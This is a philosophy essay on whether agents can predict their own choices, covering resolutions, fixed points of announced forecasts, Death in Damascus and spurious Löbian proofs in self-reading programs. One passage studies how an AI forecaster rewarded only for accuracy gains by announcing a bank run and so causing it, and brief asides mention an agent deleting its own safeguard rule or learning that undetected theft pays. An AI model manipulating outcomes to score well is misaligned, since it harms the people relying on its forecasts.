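Berislav Marušić thinks it is usually a mistake for people to take an observer's view of their own choices, though he doesn't say it is impossible. His main example, from *Evidence and Agency* (2015), is about something much harder than ordering wine, and Vavova uses it against Hájek.

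A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which would take months of training. She has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions, so judging by her record, she has a 30% chance of keeping this one. A second woman, an athlete, always keeps her resolutions, but she needs a place in the race, and the organisers give places by lottery to 30% of applicants. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on each woman running the marathon.

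According to Vavova, the first woman shouldn't look at her chances the way the bookmaker does. She can decide to go on training, so she gets a fact wrong if she treats her training like a lottery, which nobody can decide to win. She may also give up and so cause the failure she predicted.

The example raises a puzzle about resolutions. If the woman believes that she will run, she goes against her evidence. If she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. So it seems she must be irrational or insincere, or else never attempt anything difficult. Vavova thinks women considering a career in philosophy face the same puzzle, since by one estimate women held only 16.6% of full-time jobs in the field.

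Marušić's solution is that she may believe, against the evidence, that she will act when the matter is up to her and she has good reason to do it. Marušić and Schwenkler defend this in *Agency and Evidence* with the example of a runner who has an 80% chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. She can sensibly plan to run *if* she gets a place, but not to run *if* she runs. An injured ankle or a wish to stay in bed might keep her at home on the day, and she can take precautions against both, by giving up basketball or by watching inspiring films about runners. They argue that only the injury would give her a reason to withdraw, so only the injury belongs among the conditions of her plan. In their view, someone who predicts her own choice treats it as a fact to discover, when her reasoning ought to settle it.

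She should still consider her record. Marušić told Marshall, in *evidence agency and bad faith*, that ignoring all information about the likelihood of success would be "stupid". She should take the record as a sign of how hard the training will be, ask whether the race is worth the effort, and prepare accordingly, but she shouldn't use it to predict whether she will run.

It isn't clear that she can prepare well without predicting. Marušić and Schwenkler imagine her choosing whether to train alone or pay to join a group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running the marathon is worth 1,000 to her and the group costs 100. She should join if the group would raise her chance of running from 0.3 to 0.8, which is worth 500 to her, but not if it would only raise the chance from 0.75 to 0.8, which is worth 50. She could find the training hard in both cases, so to decide whether to join, she needs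 some idea of how likely she is to give up.

Marušić and Schwenkler object that probabilities like these are predictions of her own actions. They add that she would end up saying both that she will run the marathon and that there is a 20% chance she won't. But these predictions are about what she will do over the coming months, and Spohn and Levi both came to accept credences about later choices. Marušić's restriction is therefore wider than theirs in this respect, and harder to comply with.

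Vavova takes a middle position, that deliberation "complicates" prediction. The woman may have a credence that she will fail, and it should affect her plans, just as a smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail should find support and avoid starting the attempt in a stressful month. But this credence should count differently from a credence about a lottery. Vavova sketches two versions of this view. The woman could be more confident of success than her record suggests, though this would break the usual rule that credences should match known chances. Or she could accept the estimate her record suggests but hold it less firmly than she would hold lottery odds.

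It seems better to hold the estimate less firmly, since a few past resolutions are weaker evidence than the rules of a lottery. But the bookmaker has the same reason to do so, so this doesn't show that the woman should see her chances differently because she is the one deciding. Vavova also says that the problem arises only to the extent that an act is hard to do. Ordering wine is easy, so the example gives the diner no reason to avoid predicting which one she will order.

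### Certain but not yet decided

The woman could use the bookmaker's number and still avoid Vavova's mistake. She could think that she has a 30% chance in the lottery and a 30% chance of keeping up her training, but that only the training is up to her. In *Decision and Prediction*, a handout for a talk to the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) defends the stronger claim that even someone who is *certain* what she will do can still have to decide to do it.

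Hieronymi argues against the claim that if a person regards some part of her future as certain, it is impossible, irrational or somehow problematic for her to make a decision about it from the same point of view. Hieronymi replies that this claim confuses being certain of an outcome with thinking that nothing one decides will change it.

| | Nothing you decide will change it | It depends on your decision |
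|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | You will die one day | A friend you trust completely says that you will adopt a child |
| **Uncertain** | You have a 30% chance of a terminal illness from a genetic condition, whatever you do | You may order red or white |

It makes no sense to decide whether to die one day, but it does make sense to plan around it. The same is true of the genetic condition, although the outcome there is uncertain. Deciding is pointless when the decision can't affect the outcome. A person can be certain of an outcome because she is certain how she will decide, and that outcome still depends on her decision.

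Hieronymi agrees with Moran that predicting is no substitute for deciding. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but your belief won't make you walk. To walk intentionally, you have to decide to, and you will decide because something about walking seems good to you.

The scientists also don't have to make you forget what they said. In another version, you pay them to make sure that you decide to walk every morning at 7:30. One cold day you decide to stay on the couch, though you are still sure they will change your mind. At 7:30 you think you may as well go. Anyone who holds the target claim has to say that just before you decided, you lost confidence in the scientists or stopped being aware of that confidence. Hieronymi finds this explanation neither natural nor necessary.

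A defender could say that a decider must see the future as open, and so can't also see it as certain. Hieronymi answers that the future has to be open only in the sense that it depends on the decision. One can settle whether twice two is four without seriously imagining that it isn't, and a parent can decide to comfort a child without picturing a future in which she refuses to.

A more troublesome objection is that anyone who is certain what she will do has already decided. If you predict your choice by going over the facts your friend would use, you may well make the decision as you go. The case of the trusted friend avoids this, because her word alone makes you certain that you will adopt the child. You say, "Yes, I know I will," but you don't yet see the reasons for adopting and still have to think it through. As you do, you become surer that she was right about you.

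The example of the friend is better than that of the neuroscientists because the friend has no control over you. The neuroscientists can guarantee your decision whatever you do beforehand, so a critic might say that the decision is impervious after all.

The example is also hard to reconcile with Liu and Price's version of the thesis, since you hold a credence about your choice, based on evidence, while you are making it. They could reply that you keep the friend's forecast as a record but set it aside, as with the phone's forecast. But you haven't set it aside if your confidence in it grows as you deliberate. They could also say that you alternate between weighing reasons and thinking about your friend. People may do this, but it lets you keep the forecast throughout.

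It is less clear that the example refutes Levi, whose weak thesis concerns absolute certainty. Very few people would stake everything they owned on a friend's prediction to win a penny. If you allow even a tiny chance that your friend is wrong, then by Levi's standard not adopting remains a serious possibility, and you have a decision to make in the ordinary way. The example does show that people can be as sure as they normally get about what they will do and still have to decide.

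The marathon case differs because the friend predicts something you would want yourself to do. Hieronymi calls such cases happy. In unhappy cases, your evidence and your reasons point to incompatible futures. Sometimes you can change what you expect to happen. A parent who knows she will give in to a crying child can leave the room and let her partner take over. Otherwise you may have to settle for second best. Professor Procrastinate, who knows he would never finish a book review on time, can decline to write it. White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes someone who would like to ring their mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something hurtful. Hieronymi reports that White suggests sending an email instead.

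Hieronymi thinks the problem in all these cases is that you can't count on yourself, not that you made the prediction. A note in *Prediction and Decision*, the draft paper for the talk, applies this to Marušić. Evidence of weakness can show how difficult a plan is and also support a prediction that it will fail. The note concedes that this may leave Marušić's problem unanswered.

The remaining problem is how the woman can sincerely resolve to run if she thinks there is only a 30% chance that she will. The answer depends on whether intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. Marušić told Marshall that someone who outright intends to do something should believe outright that they will do it. Otherwise they could say "I'll be faithful to you" and add that there is a good chance they won't. Other philosophers, such as Michael Bratman, deny that intending requires this belief.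 If they are right, the woman can sincerely resolve to run and still accept the 30% estimate. Promises are harder to reconcile with this kind of doubt, because someone else will rely on them. If she promised a sponsor that she would run and kept quiet about her record, she would be misleading the sponsor, whatever she intended.

### An agent with a separate self-model

An artificial agent could have one component that chooses and another that predicts the choice. If the two run in parallel, the agent resembles Partial Dice Head and can have a forecast of its choice the whole time it is choosing. If they have to take turns on the same processor, it resembles Total Dice Head and will have gaps in its forecasting. The agent's designer therefore determines whether limited attention interrupts prediction.

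Transparency depends on what one counts as the agent. If one component supplies estimates and another makes the final choice, the predictor is to the chooser what the phone is to the guest. In Moran's sense of "agent", as Liu and Price understand it, the estimates don't belong to the agent, so the crowding-out thesis can still be true of the agent. If the agent is the whole system, it has option-credences while it deliberates, and the thesis is false. The tennis example suggests that if the system did whatever the predictor predicted, the predictor would be part of what makes the choice.

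An agent in Moran's sense must also take responsibility for what it decides. The dice-driven creatures don't, and Liu and Price's examples don't show whether a more sophisticated machine could. If it couldn't, their argument from transparency wouldn't apply to it, and only practical limits, such as a shared processor, could stop it from predicting a choice while making it.

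## What happens when a prediction changes the choice it predicts?

If an agent can forecast a choice while making it, knowing the forecast may change the choice. This is easiest to see when the forecast comes from outside the agent. The machine that predicts Bob accurately in secret fails once he can see its predictions, because he then does the opposite.

### Why no machine can tell Bob what he will do

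Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* traces the failure to three assumptions that can't all be true:

- Prediction: there is a process that accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- Rebellion: there is a process that, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: someone can run the two together, so that the predictor's output goes to the rebel.

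Suppose Bob, the rebel, is choosing between porridge and prunes. If the predictor outputs "porridge", then Prediction implies that he has porridge and Rebellion implies that he doesn't. If it outputs "prunes", the same contradiction follows. So if the two processes run together, either the prediction is wrong or Bob doesn't rebel.

The halting problem has the same structure. If a program could check whether any program would eventually stop or run forever, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The second program would be easy to write if the checker existed, so the checker can't exist. People usually resolve the grandfather paradox the other way, by concluding that a time traveller can't kill his own grandfather, which amounts to giving up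 Rebellion.

In Bob's case, Rebellion is hard to give up because it is easy to build something that rebels. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. The box has no free will and can be completely deterministic. Even a predictor that knew exactly how the box works and had unlimited time and computing power would have no correct prediction to feed it, because the box acts only after receiving the prediction and then does the opposite.

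Ismael argues that this is compatible with determinism. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence with complete knowledge of a deterministic universe could predict everything in it. Ismael replies that the whole state of such a universe fixes its future, but nothing inside the universe can know the whole state. However many facts a predictor collects, it can't establish that it has them all, and something it has missed could still interfere.

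Askell therefore gives up Prediction and accepts that "deliberation limits prediction". This thesis is weaker than the crowding-out thesis, since agents can still predict most of their choices under it, but it is also broader because it covers predictions by onlookers. Askell doubts that it should worry anyone much, since it would not be surprising if accurate prediction were often impossible when the prediction helps to cause what happens.

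### Secret forecasts

The breakfast example comes from Donald MacKay, a brain scientist who credited the logical point to a 1950 paper by Karl Popper. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay imagines a super-observer who can see every detail of your brain. He argues that this observer couldn't deduce a prediction of your breakfast "which he could offer you without fear of contradiction", because reading the prediction would change the brain state from which he deduced it. If the observer tried to allow for that change, he would have to allow for the effects of allowing for it, and so on without end. But if your brain is deterministic, he can predict your choice accurately as long as he doesn't tell you the prediction.

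MacKay applied this to every voluntary choice, not just those of rebels. That seems right if he means only that you could contradict the prediction, but it doesn't follow that you would. Someone who loves porridge and hates prunes will probably have porridge even after a scientist tells her she will.

Keeping a prediction secret doesn't always stop it from changing the choice, either. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver after reading his record. The driver can tell from the refusal that the insurer expects him to have another accident, so he takes more care. Scriven then considers someone who wants to falsify a prediction, knows everything the predictor knows, and has time to work out what follows from it. Because this person can calculate the secret prediction and do the opposite, Scriven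 argues that the predictor can't rationally reach a correct prediction even in private.

Scriven's result depends on the rebel knowing what the predictor knows. A researcher who sees the machine's output before Bob does can write in her notebook, "The machine will print 'porridge', so Bob will have prunes", and be right as long as Bob can't work out what she wrote. Scriven also points out that the number of predictors a rebel can defy is at most one less than the number of alternatives he has. If Bob can choose only porridge or prunes, and one person predicts each, he must prove one of them right. These arguments limit predictions that reach the agent, whether by announcement or by the agent's own calculation, but they don't show that Bob's choice is unpredictable in itself.

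### Announcements that stay true

An announced prediction can be correct if the predictor accounts for how the agent will respond to it. Let *p* be the announced probability that the agent does some act, and let *f*(*p*) be the probability that the agent does it after hearing *p*. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls *p* a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that the prediction is still correct after the agent has heard it.

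Suppose the diner's friend announces the probability that she will order red. Here are three ways the diner might respond:

| Response to the announcement | *f*(*p*) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Strict contrarian, like Bob | 1 if *p* is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |
| Mild contrarian | 0.9 − 0.6*p* | 0.5625 |
| Strict conformist | 0 if *p* is below 0.5, otherwise 1 | 0 and 1 |

For the mild contrarian, the friend needs *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, so 1.6*p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5625. If she announces 56.25%, the chance of red is also 56.25%.

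She could also find this number by working through the corrections that MacKay thought were hopeless. If she announced 0.9, the chance of red would be 0.36. If she allowed for that and announced 0.36, it would be 0.684. Continuing gives 0.490, 0.606, 0.536 and 0.578. Each correction is 60% as large as the one before, so the numbers close in on 0.5625. The regress never ends, but she can find its limit by solving one equation. MacKay's *Man as a Mechanism* (1960) describes a similar case. A scientist who wants to tell you how fast you are breathing can calculate how the excitement of reading the description will affect your breathing, and write down a figure that your breathing will then match. MacKay denied that the scientist could do this for the part of the brain that takes in the description.

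The strict conformist has two fixed points, and both predictions are self-fulfilling. If her friend says she will certainly order red, she does, and if her friend says she certainly won't, she doesn't. The friend will be right either way, so even perfect knowledge of the diner doesn't settle which prediction the friend should announce. By choosing a prediction, the friend in effect chooses whether the diner orders red.

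A fixed point must exist whenever the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in *p* never makes *f*(*p*) jump. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, *f*(*p*) can't be lower than *p* when *p* is 0 or higher than *p* when *p* is 1. If *f* doesn't jump, the two must therefore be equal for some *p* from 0 to 1. For choices with more than two options, Oesterheld and colleagues use the more general Brouwer fixed point theorem. The idea appeared earlier in economics. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) cite 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Herbert Simon.

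Bob escapes prediction because his chance of having porridge jumps from 1 to 0 at exactly 50%, which requires him to tell 50% from 49.9999%. If he can't read the display perfectly, so that his chance of having porridge falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the announced figure rises from 49% to 51%, the machine can print "50%" and be correct. Scriven overlooked a similar case when he argued that a rebel could falsify statistical predictions too. He proposed that someone predicted to choose a certain way *r*% of the time should do so (100 − *r*)% of the time, but this makes the prediction true when *r* is 50.

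A forecast of 50% isn't much use to anyone planning Bob's breakfast. And a predictor that has to name one option can't avoid the problem by giving a probability. Ismael's box, for example, accepts only "red" or "green" as a prediction.

### Rewarding accuracy

Even when a fixed point exists, a predictor may have a reason to announce something else. Suppose the friend is penalized by the square of the gap between the probability she announces and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the diner orders red and 0 otherwise. If the announcement can't affect the order, the friend does best on average by announcing her true credence. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper, and forecasters commonly use them to encourage honesty.

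Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this no longer holds when predictions influence outcomes. For every strictly proper scoring rule, some agents have exactly one fixed point but score better with a different announcement. They also show that, for smooth response functions drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring announcement is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

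The mild contrarian illustrates why. If the friend announces 0.5625, her expected penalty is 0.2461. If she announces 0.545, the chance of red rises to 0.573, and her expected penalty falls to 0.2455. The second announcement is slightly wrong, but it moves the diner's choice a little further from fifty-fifty, which makes the choice easier to predict.

The gain there is tiny, but it can matter more. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability *p*, the chance of a run is

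*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

This has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. But under the squared penalty, the AI minimizes its expected penalty by announcing that a run is certain. The chance of a run is then 94.6%, and the expected penalty is 0.054. Its best reassuring forecast is about 3%, with an expected penalty of 0.078. An AI rewarded only for accuracy would therefore have a reason to cause the run, even though a forecast of 10% would have been exactly correct.

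For forecasts with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best announcement arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. They prove that no scoring rule can do this in general for three or more outcomes. Another approach is to stop rewarding the predictor for its influence. If its trainers repeatedly fit it to the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts, as the friend did with her corrections, the forecasts it settles on are fixed points.

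Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting what will happen under each possible choice instead. In their example, policymakers impose social distancing if a forecaster puts the probability of many Covid cases above one half, and distancing always prevents the cases. No single probability is correct, because a high one leads to few cases and a low one to many. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which things can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition, which here is the policy.

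This is a good way to advise someone making a decision. It tells the policymakers what would follow from each option without predicting which one they will take. But it works only if predictions of their choice don't affect the result in any other way. In some decision problems, someone else has already predicted the choice and acted on the prediction.

### An appointment with Death

Askell suggests that if Bob is his own prediction machine, he might be unable to defy his own predictions, because he can't help forming an accurate forecast between making up his mind and acting. That forecast comes too late to affect his choice, but an earlier one could affect it, and this needn't involve a fallacy. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, having predicted that he will eat porridge gives him a reason to have prunes.

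An agent that isn't trying to defy a prediction can end up in the same position. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, as already scheduled in Death's appointment book. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) turns this into a decision problem. Death predicts people perfectly and wrote the appointment before the meeting in Damascus. Survival is worth 1,000,000 to the agent, and fleeing costs her 1,000.

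| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999,000 | −1,000 |

Let *q* be the agent's credence that she will flee. Since Death's prediction is perfect, *q* is also her credence that Death will be in Aleppo. Causal decision theory treats Death's destination as already settled, so she values her options like this:

- staying: *q* × 1,000,000
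- fleeing: (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

If she is sure that she will stay, staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth 999,000, so she should flee. If she is sure that she will flee, fleeing is worth −1,000 and staying is worth 1,000,000, so she should stay. Whichever choice she is sure she will make, she should make the other one, even though all she wants is to live and to avoid an expensive journey.

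The two options are equally good when 2,000,000*q* = 999,000, or *q* = 0.4995. Below that she should flee, and above it she should stay. At 0.4995, the causal rule favors neither city, so she has no reason to falsify her forecast. Bob has no such stable forecast, because he does something definite whatever he hears.

This happens even if Death predicts imperfectly. If he is right 90% of the time whichever city she chooses, her credence that he will be in Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8*q*, and the balance point moves only slightly, to *q* = 0.4994. The same instability arises whenever his accuracy is above 50.05%.

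### Deliberation as a series of revisions

An agent who jumps from one certainty to the other will never reach the balance point. Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways the loop could end. She could go on believing she will stay even as she rides to Aleppo, keep revising her beliefs until Death arrives, or give up after some number of rounds and act on whatever she then believes. Or she could settle into uncertainty about her own act that further thought doesn't change.

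Brian Skyrms worked out how deliberation could lead to such a state, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) describes the process. The agent begins with some credence that she will choose each option and calculates the options' expected utilities. She then raises her credence in the better-looking option in proportion to the difference. Because her leaning is evidence about what Death has predicted, she recalculates and adjusts again. She stops if she becomes certain of an option or if the two have equal expected utility.

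Suppose she starts with *q* = 0.2 and moves it by 0.25 for every 1,000,000 of difference in value:

| Credence that she will flee | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2000 | 200,000 | 799,000 |
| 0.3498 | 349,750 | 649,250 |
| 0.4246 | 424,625 | 574,375 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 0.4995 | 499,500 | 499,500 |

Each revision halves her distance from 0.4995. But if she moved *q* by 1 for every 1,000,000, she would alternate between 0.2 and 0.799 forever. Skyrms avoids this oscillation by treating the adjustment as continuous. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking both boxes always looks better to a causal agent, so her credence that she will do so rises to 1.

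This is probably the best case for saying that option-credences are useful. Spohn and Joyce agree that an option's probability normally makes no difference to its own expected utility. Here, the agent's credence that she will flee affects her choice indirectly, because she uses it to infer where Death is likely to be. If anything, the evidence that she will flee counts against fleeing, so she isn't reasoning that she should flee because she probably will.

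But only a causal decision theorist needs the credence. Under evidential decision theory, staying means dying in Damascus, which is worth 0, and fleeing means dying in Aleppo, which is worth −1,000, so she should stay whatever the value of *q*. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict with their own theory, under which an agent should choose as though she were determining the output of her decision procedure everywhere it appears, including in Death's prediction.

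A defender of the crowding-out thesis could also reject the problem, as Levi rejected some versions of Newcomb's problem. If the agent has no credence that she will flee, she has none about where Death will be, so she cannot use the causal rule to choose.

### Should she stay at the balance point?

Causal decision theorists disagree about what it means to end deliberation at 0.4995. Khan explains that in Skyrms's model the agent can choose only to stay or to flee, so she is undecided. Joyce allows a mixed act, letting a chance device send her to Aleppo with the right probability. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and he also has deliberation end in a mixed decision. Ending at the balance point is attractive because an agent who is certain that she is going to Aleppo already wishes she were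 staying, whereas an agent at the balance point doesn't prefer either city.

Her indifference doesn't settle whether she flees or stays, so she needs something to break the tie, and once it is broken she knows where she is going. Suppose she uses a digit of pi, and the digit she looks up means going to Aleppo. Her credence that she will flee rises to nearly 1, and the causal rule now favours staying. She can follow the digit only if she stops deliberating once she has read it. A defender can say that she chose the mixed act and should carry it out, but she is then no longer doing what the causal rule recommends on her latest evidence.

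Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, raises the more technical objection that in many cases of this kind, Arntzenius's proposal and a similar one by David Wallace depend on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. He tentatively defends Joyce's alternative, which also involves gradual deliberation.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the balance point. The agent chooses a city using the digits of pi, which Death can predict, so she dies in either city, and 49.95% of the time she has also wasted 1,000 on the journey. They think she should obviously stay. A causal theorist can answer that she would have lived if she had gone to the other city. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, so it won't change the mind of anyone who has already taken a side there.

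Their other objection is harder to answer. Suppose someone offers the agent, for a price of 1, a coin whose tosses even Death can't predict. Letting the coin choose her city would give her a 50% chance of surviving, with an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499,499. At the balance point, she values staying and fleeing at 499,500 each, so she turns the coin down even though she is certain that she will die without it.

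She gets the figure of 499,500 by treating her chance of finding Death in a city as independent of whether she goes there. A causal theorist will insist that this is the right way to evaluate an act that can't change Death's plans. But the result doesn't come from a mistaken forecast. If she lets the digits decide, she is 49.95% likely to flee, and she can believe this while also knowing that Death will be waiting for her.

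## What goes wrong when a program can prove what it will do?

The agent who met Death in Damascus could stay unsure where she would go, but a computer program may not be able to stay unsure what it will do. If it can read its own source code and the code of everything around it, and nothing in either is random, it can in principle deduce what it will do before it does it. It then has trouble working out what would happen if it did something else.

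Formal logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, whatever B is. A program that can prove it won't take some action can therefore prove both "if I take it, I get a million dollars" and "if I take it, I get nothing". Probability has a similar problem, because Jeffrey's formula gives 0/0 for any act the agent is certain it won't do.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how bad this can get with the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The whole situation consists of two short programs:

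- The environment pays 10 if the agent takes the ten and 5 if the agent takes the five.
- The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

The programs can refer to each other and to themselves through quining, a standard programming trick. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. This is surprising because nothing in the environment makes the five worth more, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten.

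The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. One might expect such a system to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P. Löb showed that it can do so only when it can already prove P itself. Writing □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

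□(□P → P) → □P

The derivation uses a sentence L built to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the system proves □P → P.

1. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and the two together give P. So the system can show that □L → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P gives □L → P.
3. That is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
4. It can therefore prove □L, and by line 2 it can prove P.

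Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search will turn up a proof that favours the five, and its rule makes it take the five.
3. It gets 5, so the claim about the five is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten, so "if it takes the ten it gets 0" has a false premise and is also true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning, because it has the code of both programs.
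6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake. P is true because the agent takes the five. The system can also prove "if the agent takes the ten it gets 10" directly from the environment's code. This doesn't contradict P, because the two statements together imply only that the agent won't take the ten. More thought wouldn't help, since a longer search lets the agent find the proof.

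Joyce warned against reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should". This agent reasons similarly, but from certainty rather than likelihood. If it can prove that it will take the five, it can also prove that the ten is worth nothing, and under its rule that is a reason to take the five.

### How contrived is the example?

The agent's rule is lopsided, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the five. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this is slightly cheating. A fairer agent would accept any proof of what the two actions yield and then take the action with the higher payoff. If it searched short proofs first, it would take the ten here, because the straightforward proof is very short.

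That protection disappears when the environment is more complicated. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that checks proofs supplied by a separate program. The program searches only for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The agent correctly judges the proof valid and takes the worse action. So checking that every argument is valid doesn't protect an agent from a supplier that chooses which valid arguments to pass on.

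Slepnev thought a search could go wrong like this by accident. Suppose the better action's payoff comes at the end of a long computation. A genuine proof has to work through that computation, but a spurious one can skip it, so an agent that tries the shortest proofs first may find the spurious one first. If the computation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof, and nobody watching it would notice anything wrong.

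*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyzes agents that test the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and can tell whether any given statement is provable. What such an agent does depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it tests first for each action. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the five if it first tests whether the five yields 5 and whether the ten yields 0. It takes the ten if it first tests whether each bill yields 10. The spurious argument also requires the agent to know its own search order, because it infers "I will find that proof before any other" from "a proof exists".

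### Repairs that limit self-knowledge

The simplest fix is to stop the search early, before it reaches any spurious proof. But a limit low enough to do this may also rule out the intended proof, and as Slepnev pointed out, the programmer can't tell from the environment's code where to set it. A search with a limit can still find a spurious proof, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of bounded length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, developed a framework for programs with bounded proof searches and verified it with the proof checker Lean.

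Their standard example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The program reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. When it plays a copy of itself and the length limit is large enough, both programs find the proof and cooperate, even though each seems to need a proof about a proof about a proof. The self-fulfilling proof leaves both players better off here, whereas in the five-and-ten problem it costs the agent $5.

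Another repair makes certain proofs impossible. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes a rule that Slepnev worked out with Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a relative of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares applied to Death in Damascus.) The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe.

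If the agent's formal system proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would take it, and the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore contains no such proof. It also can't contain a spurious proof that taking the ten yields 0, because it can already prove that taking the ten yields 10, and the two results together would prove that the agent won't take the ten. The agent therefore uses the correct payoffs and takes the ten. In Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs the agent's code, the same rule leads the agent to take one box and get the million.

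This version needs an oracle that can tell the agent whether any given statement has a proof, which no computer program can do. Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could rewrite itself. But he proves that nothing else guarantees the best choice for his class of agents. Testing the highest possible payoff first, as in the example above, is a way of playing chicken, because if the agent could prove that it won't take the five, it would record the five as yielding the maximum.

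The trick also works only when an agent evaluates its own options. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an algorithm that considers outcomes from best to worst and selects the first action it can prove leads to the outcome being considered. If it could prove that it won't select some action, it would conclude that the action leads to the best outcome and might select it, so it plays chicken without a special rule. But suppose someone asks it what a different program should output, where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, and that program always outputs "Low". The algorithm can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", so it can also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", the result is worth 3, and it may recommend "Medium". Its recommendation doesn't change what the other program does, so no contradiction blocks the proof. Soares and Fallenstein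 think this raises the question of what has options at all, and they ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

### Uncertainty and random exploration

Real machines are never completely certain what they will do, because hardware can fail. Giving the unchosen action a small probability gets rid of the 0/0, but it doesn't make the answers sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and damage to the circuits subtracts 100. If the agent goes right, it has almost certainly been damaged, so it values going right at about 10 − 100 = −90. It therefore goes left every time and never gets the chance to learn that an undamaged agent would do better by going right.

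The agent could instead make sure it sometimes tries every action. Under epsilon-exploration, it takes each action at random with some small probability, and it can't know in advance when it will do so. If it faces similar choices often enough, it learns from experience what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too confident about which one it will take, a probabilistic way of playing chicken.

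One drawback of exploring is that the agent sometimes takes the five on purpose. Another is that exploration can mislead the agent, because an unpredictable act can have different results from one that others can foresee. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, so the agent might learn from exploration that stealing is worthwhile. But if the agent stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

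Randomness also causes problems when copies of the agent exist. cousin_it, in the discussion of his example, considers Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs a copy of the agent. If the agent and its copy explore independently, the agent taking one box by accident is no evidence that the copy did too. The agent then behaves much as causal decision theory recommends. The programmers could make the copies explore together, but they would have to tell the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out for itself.

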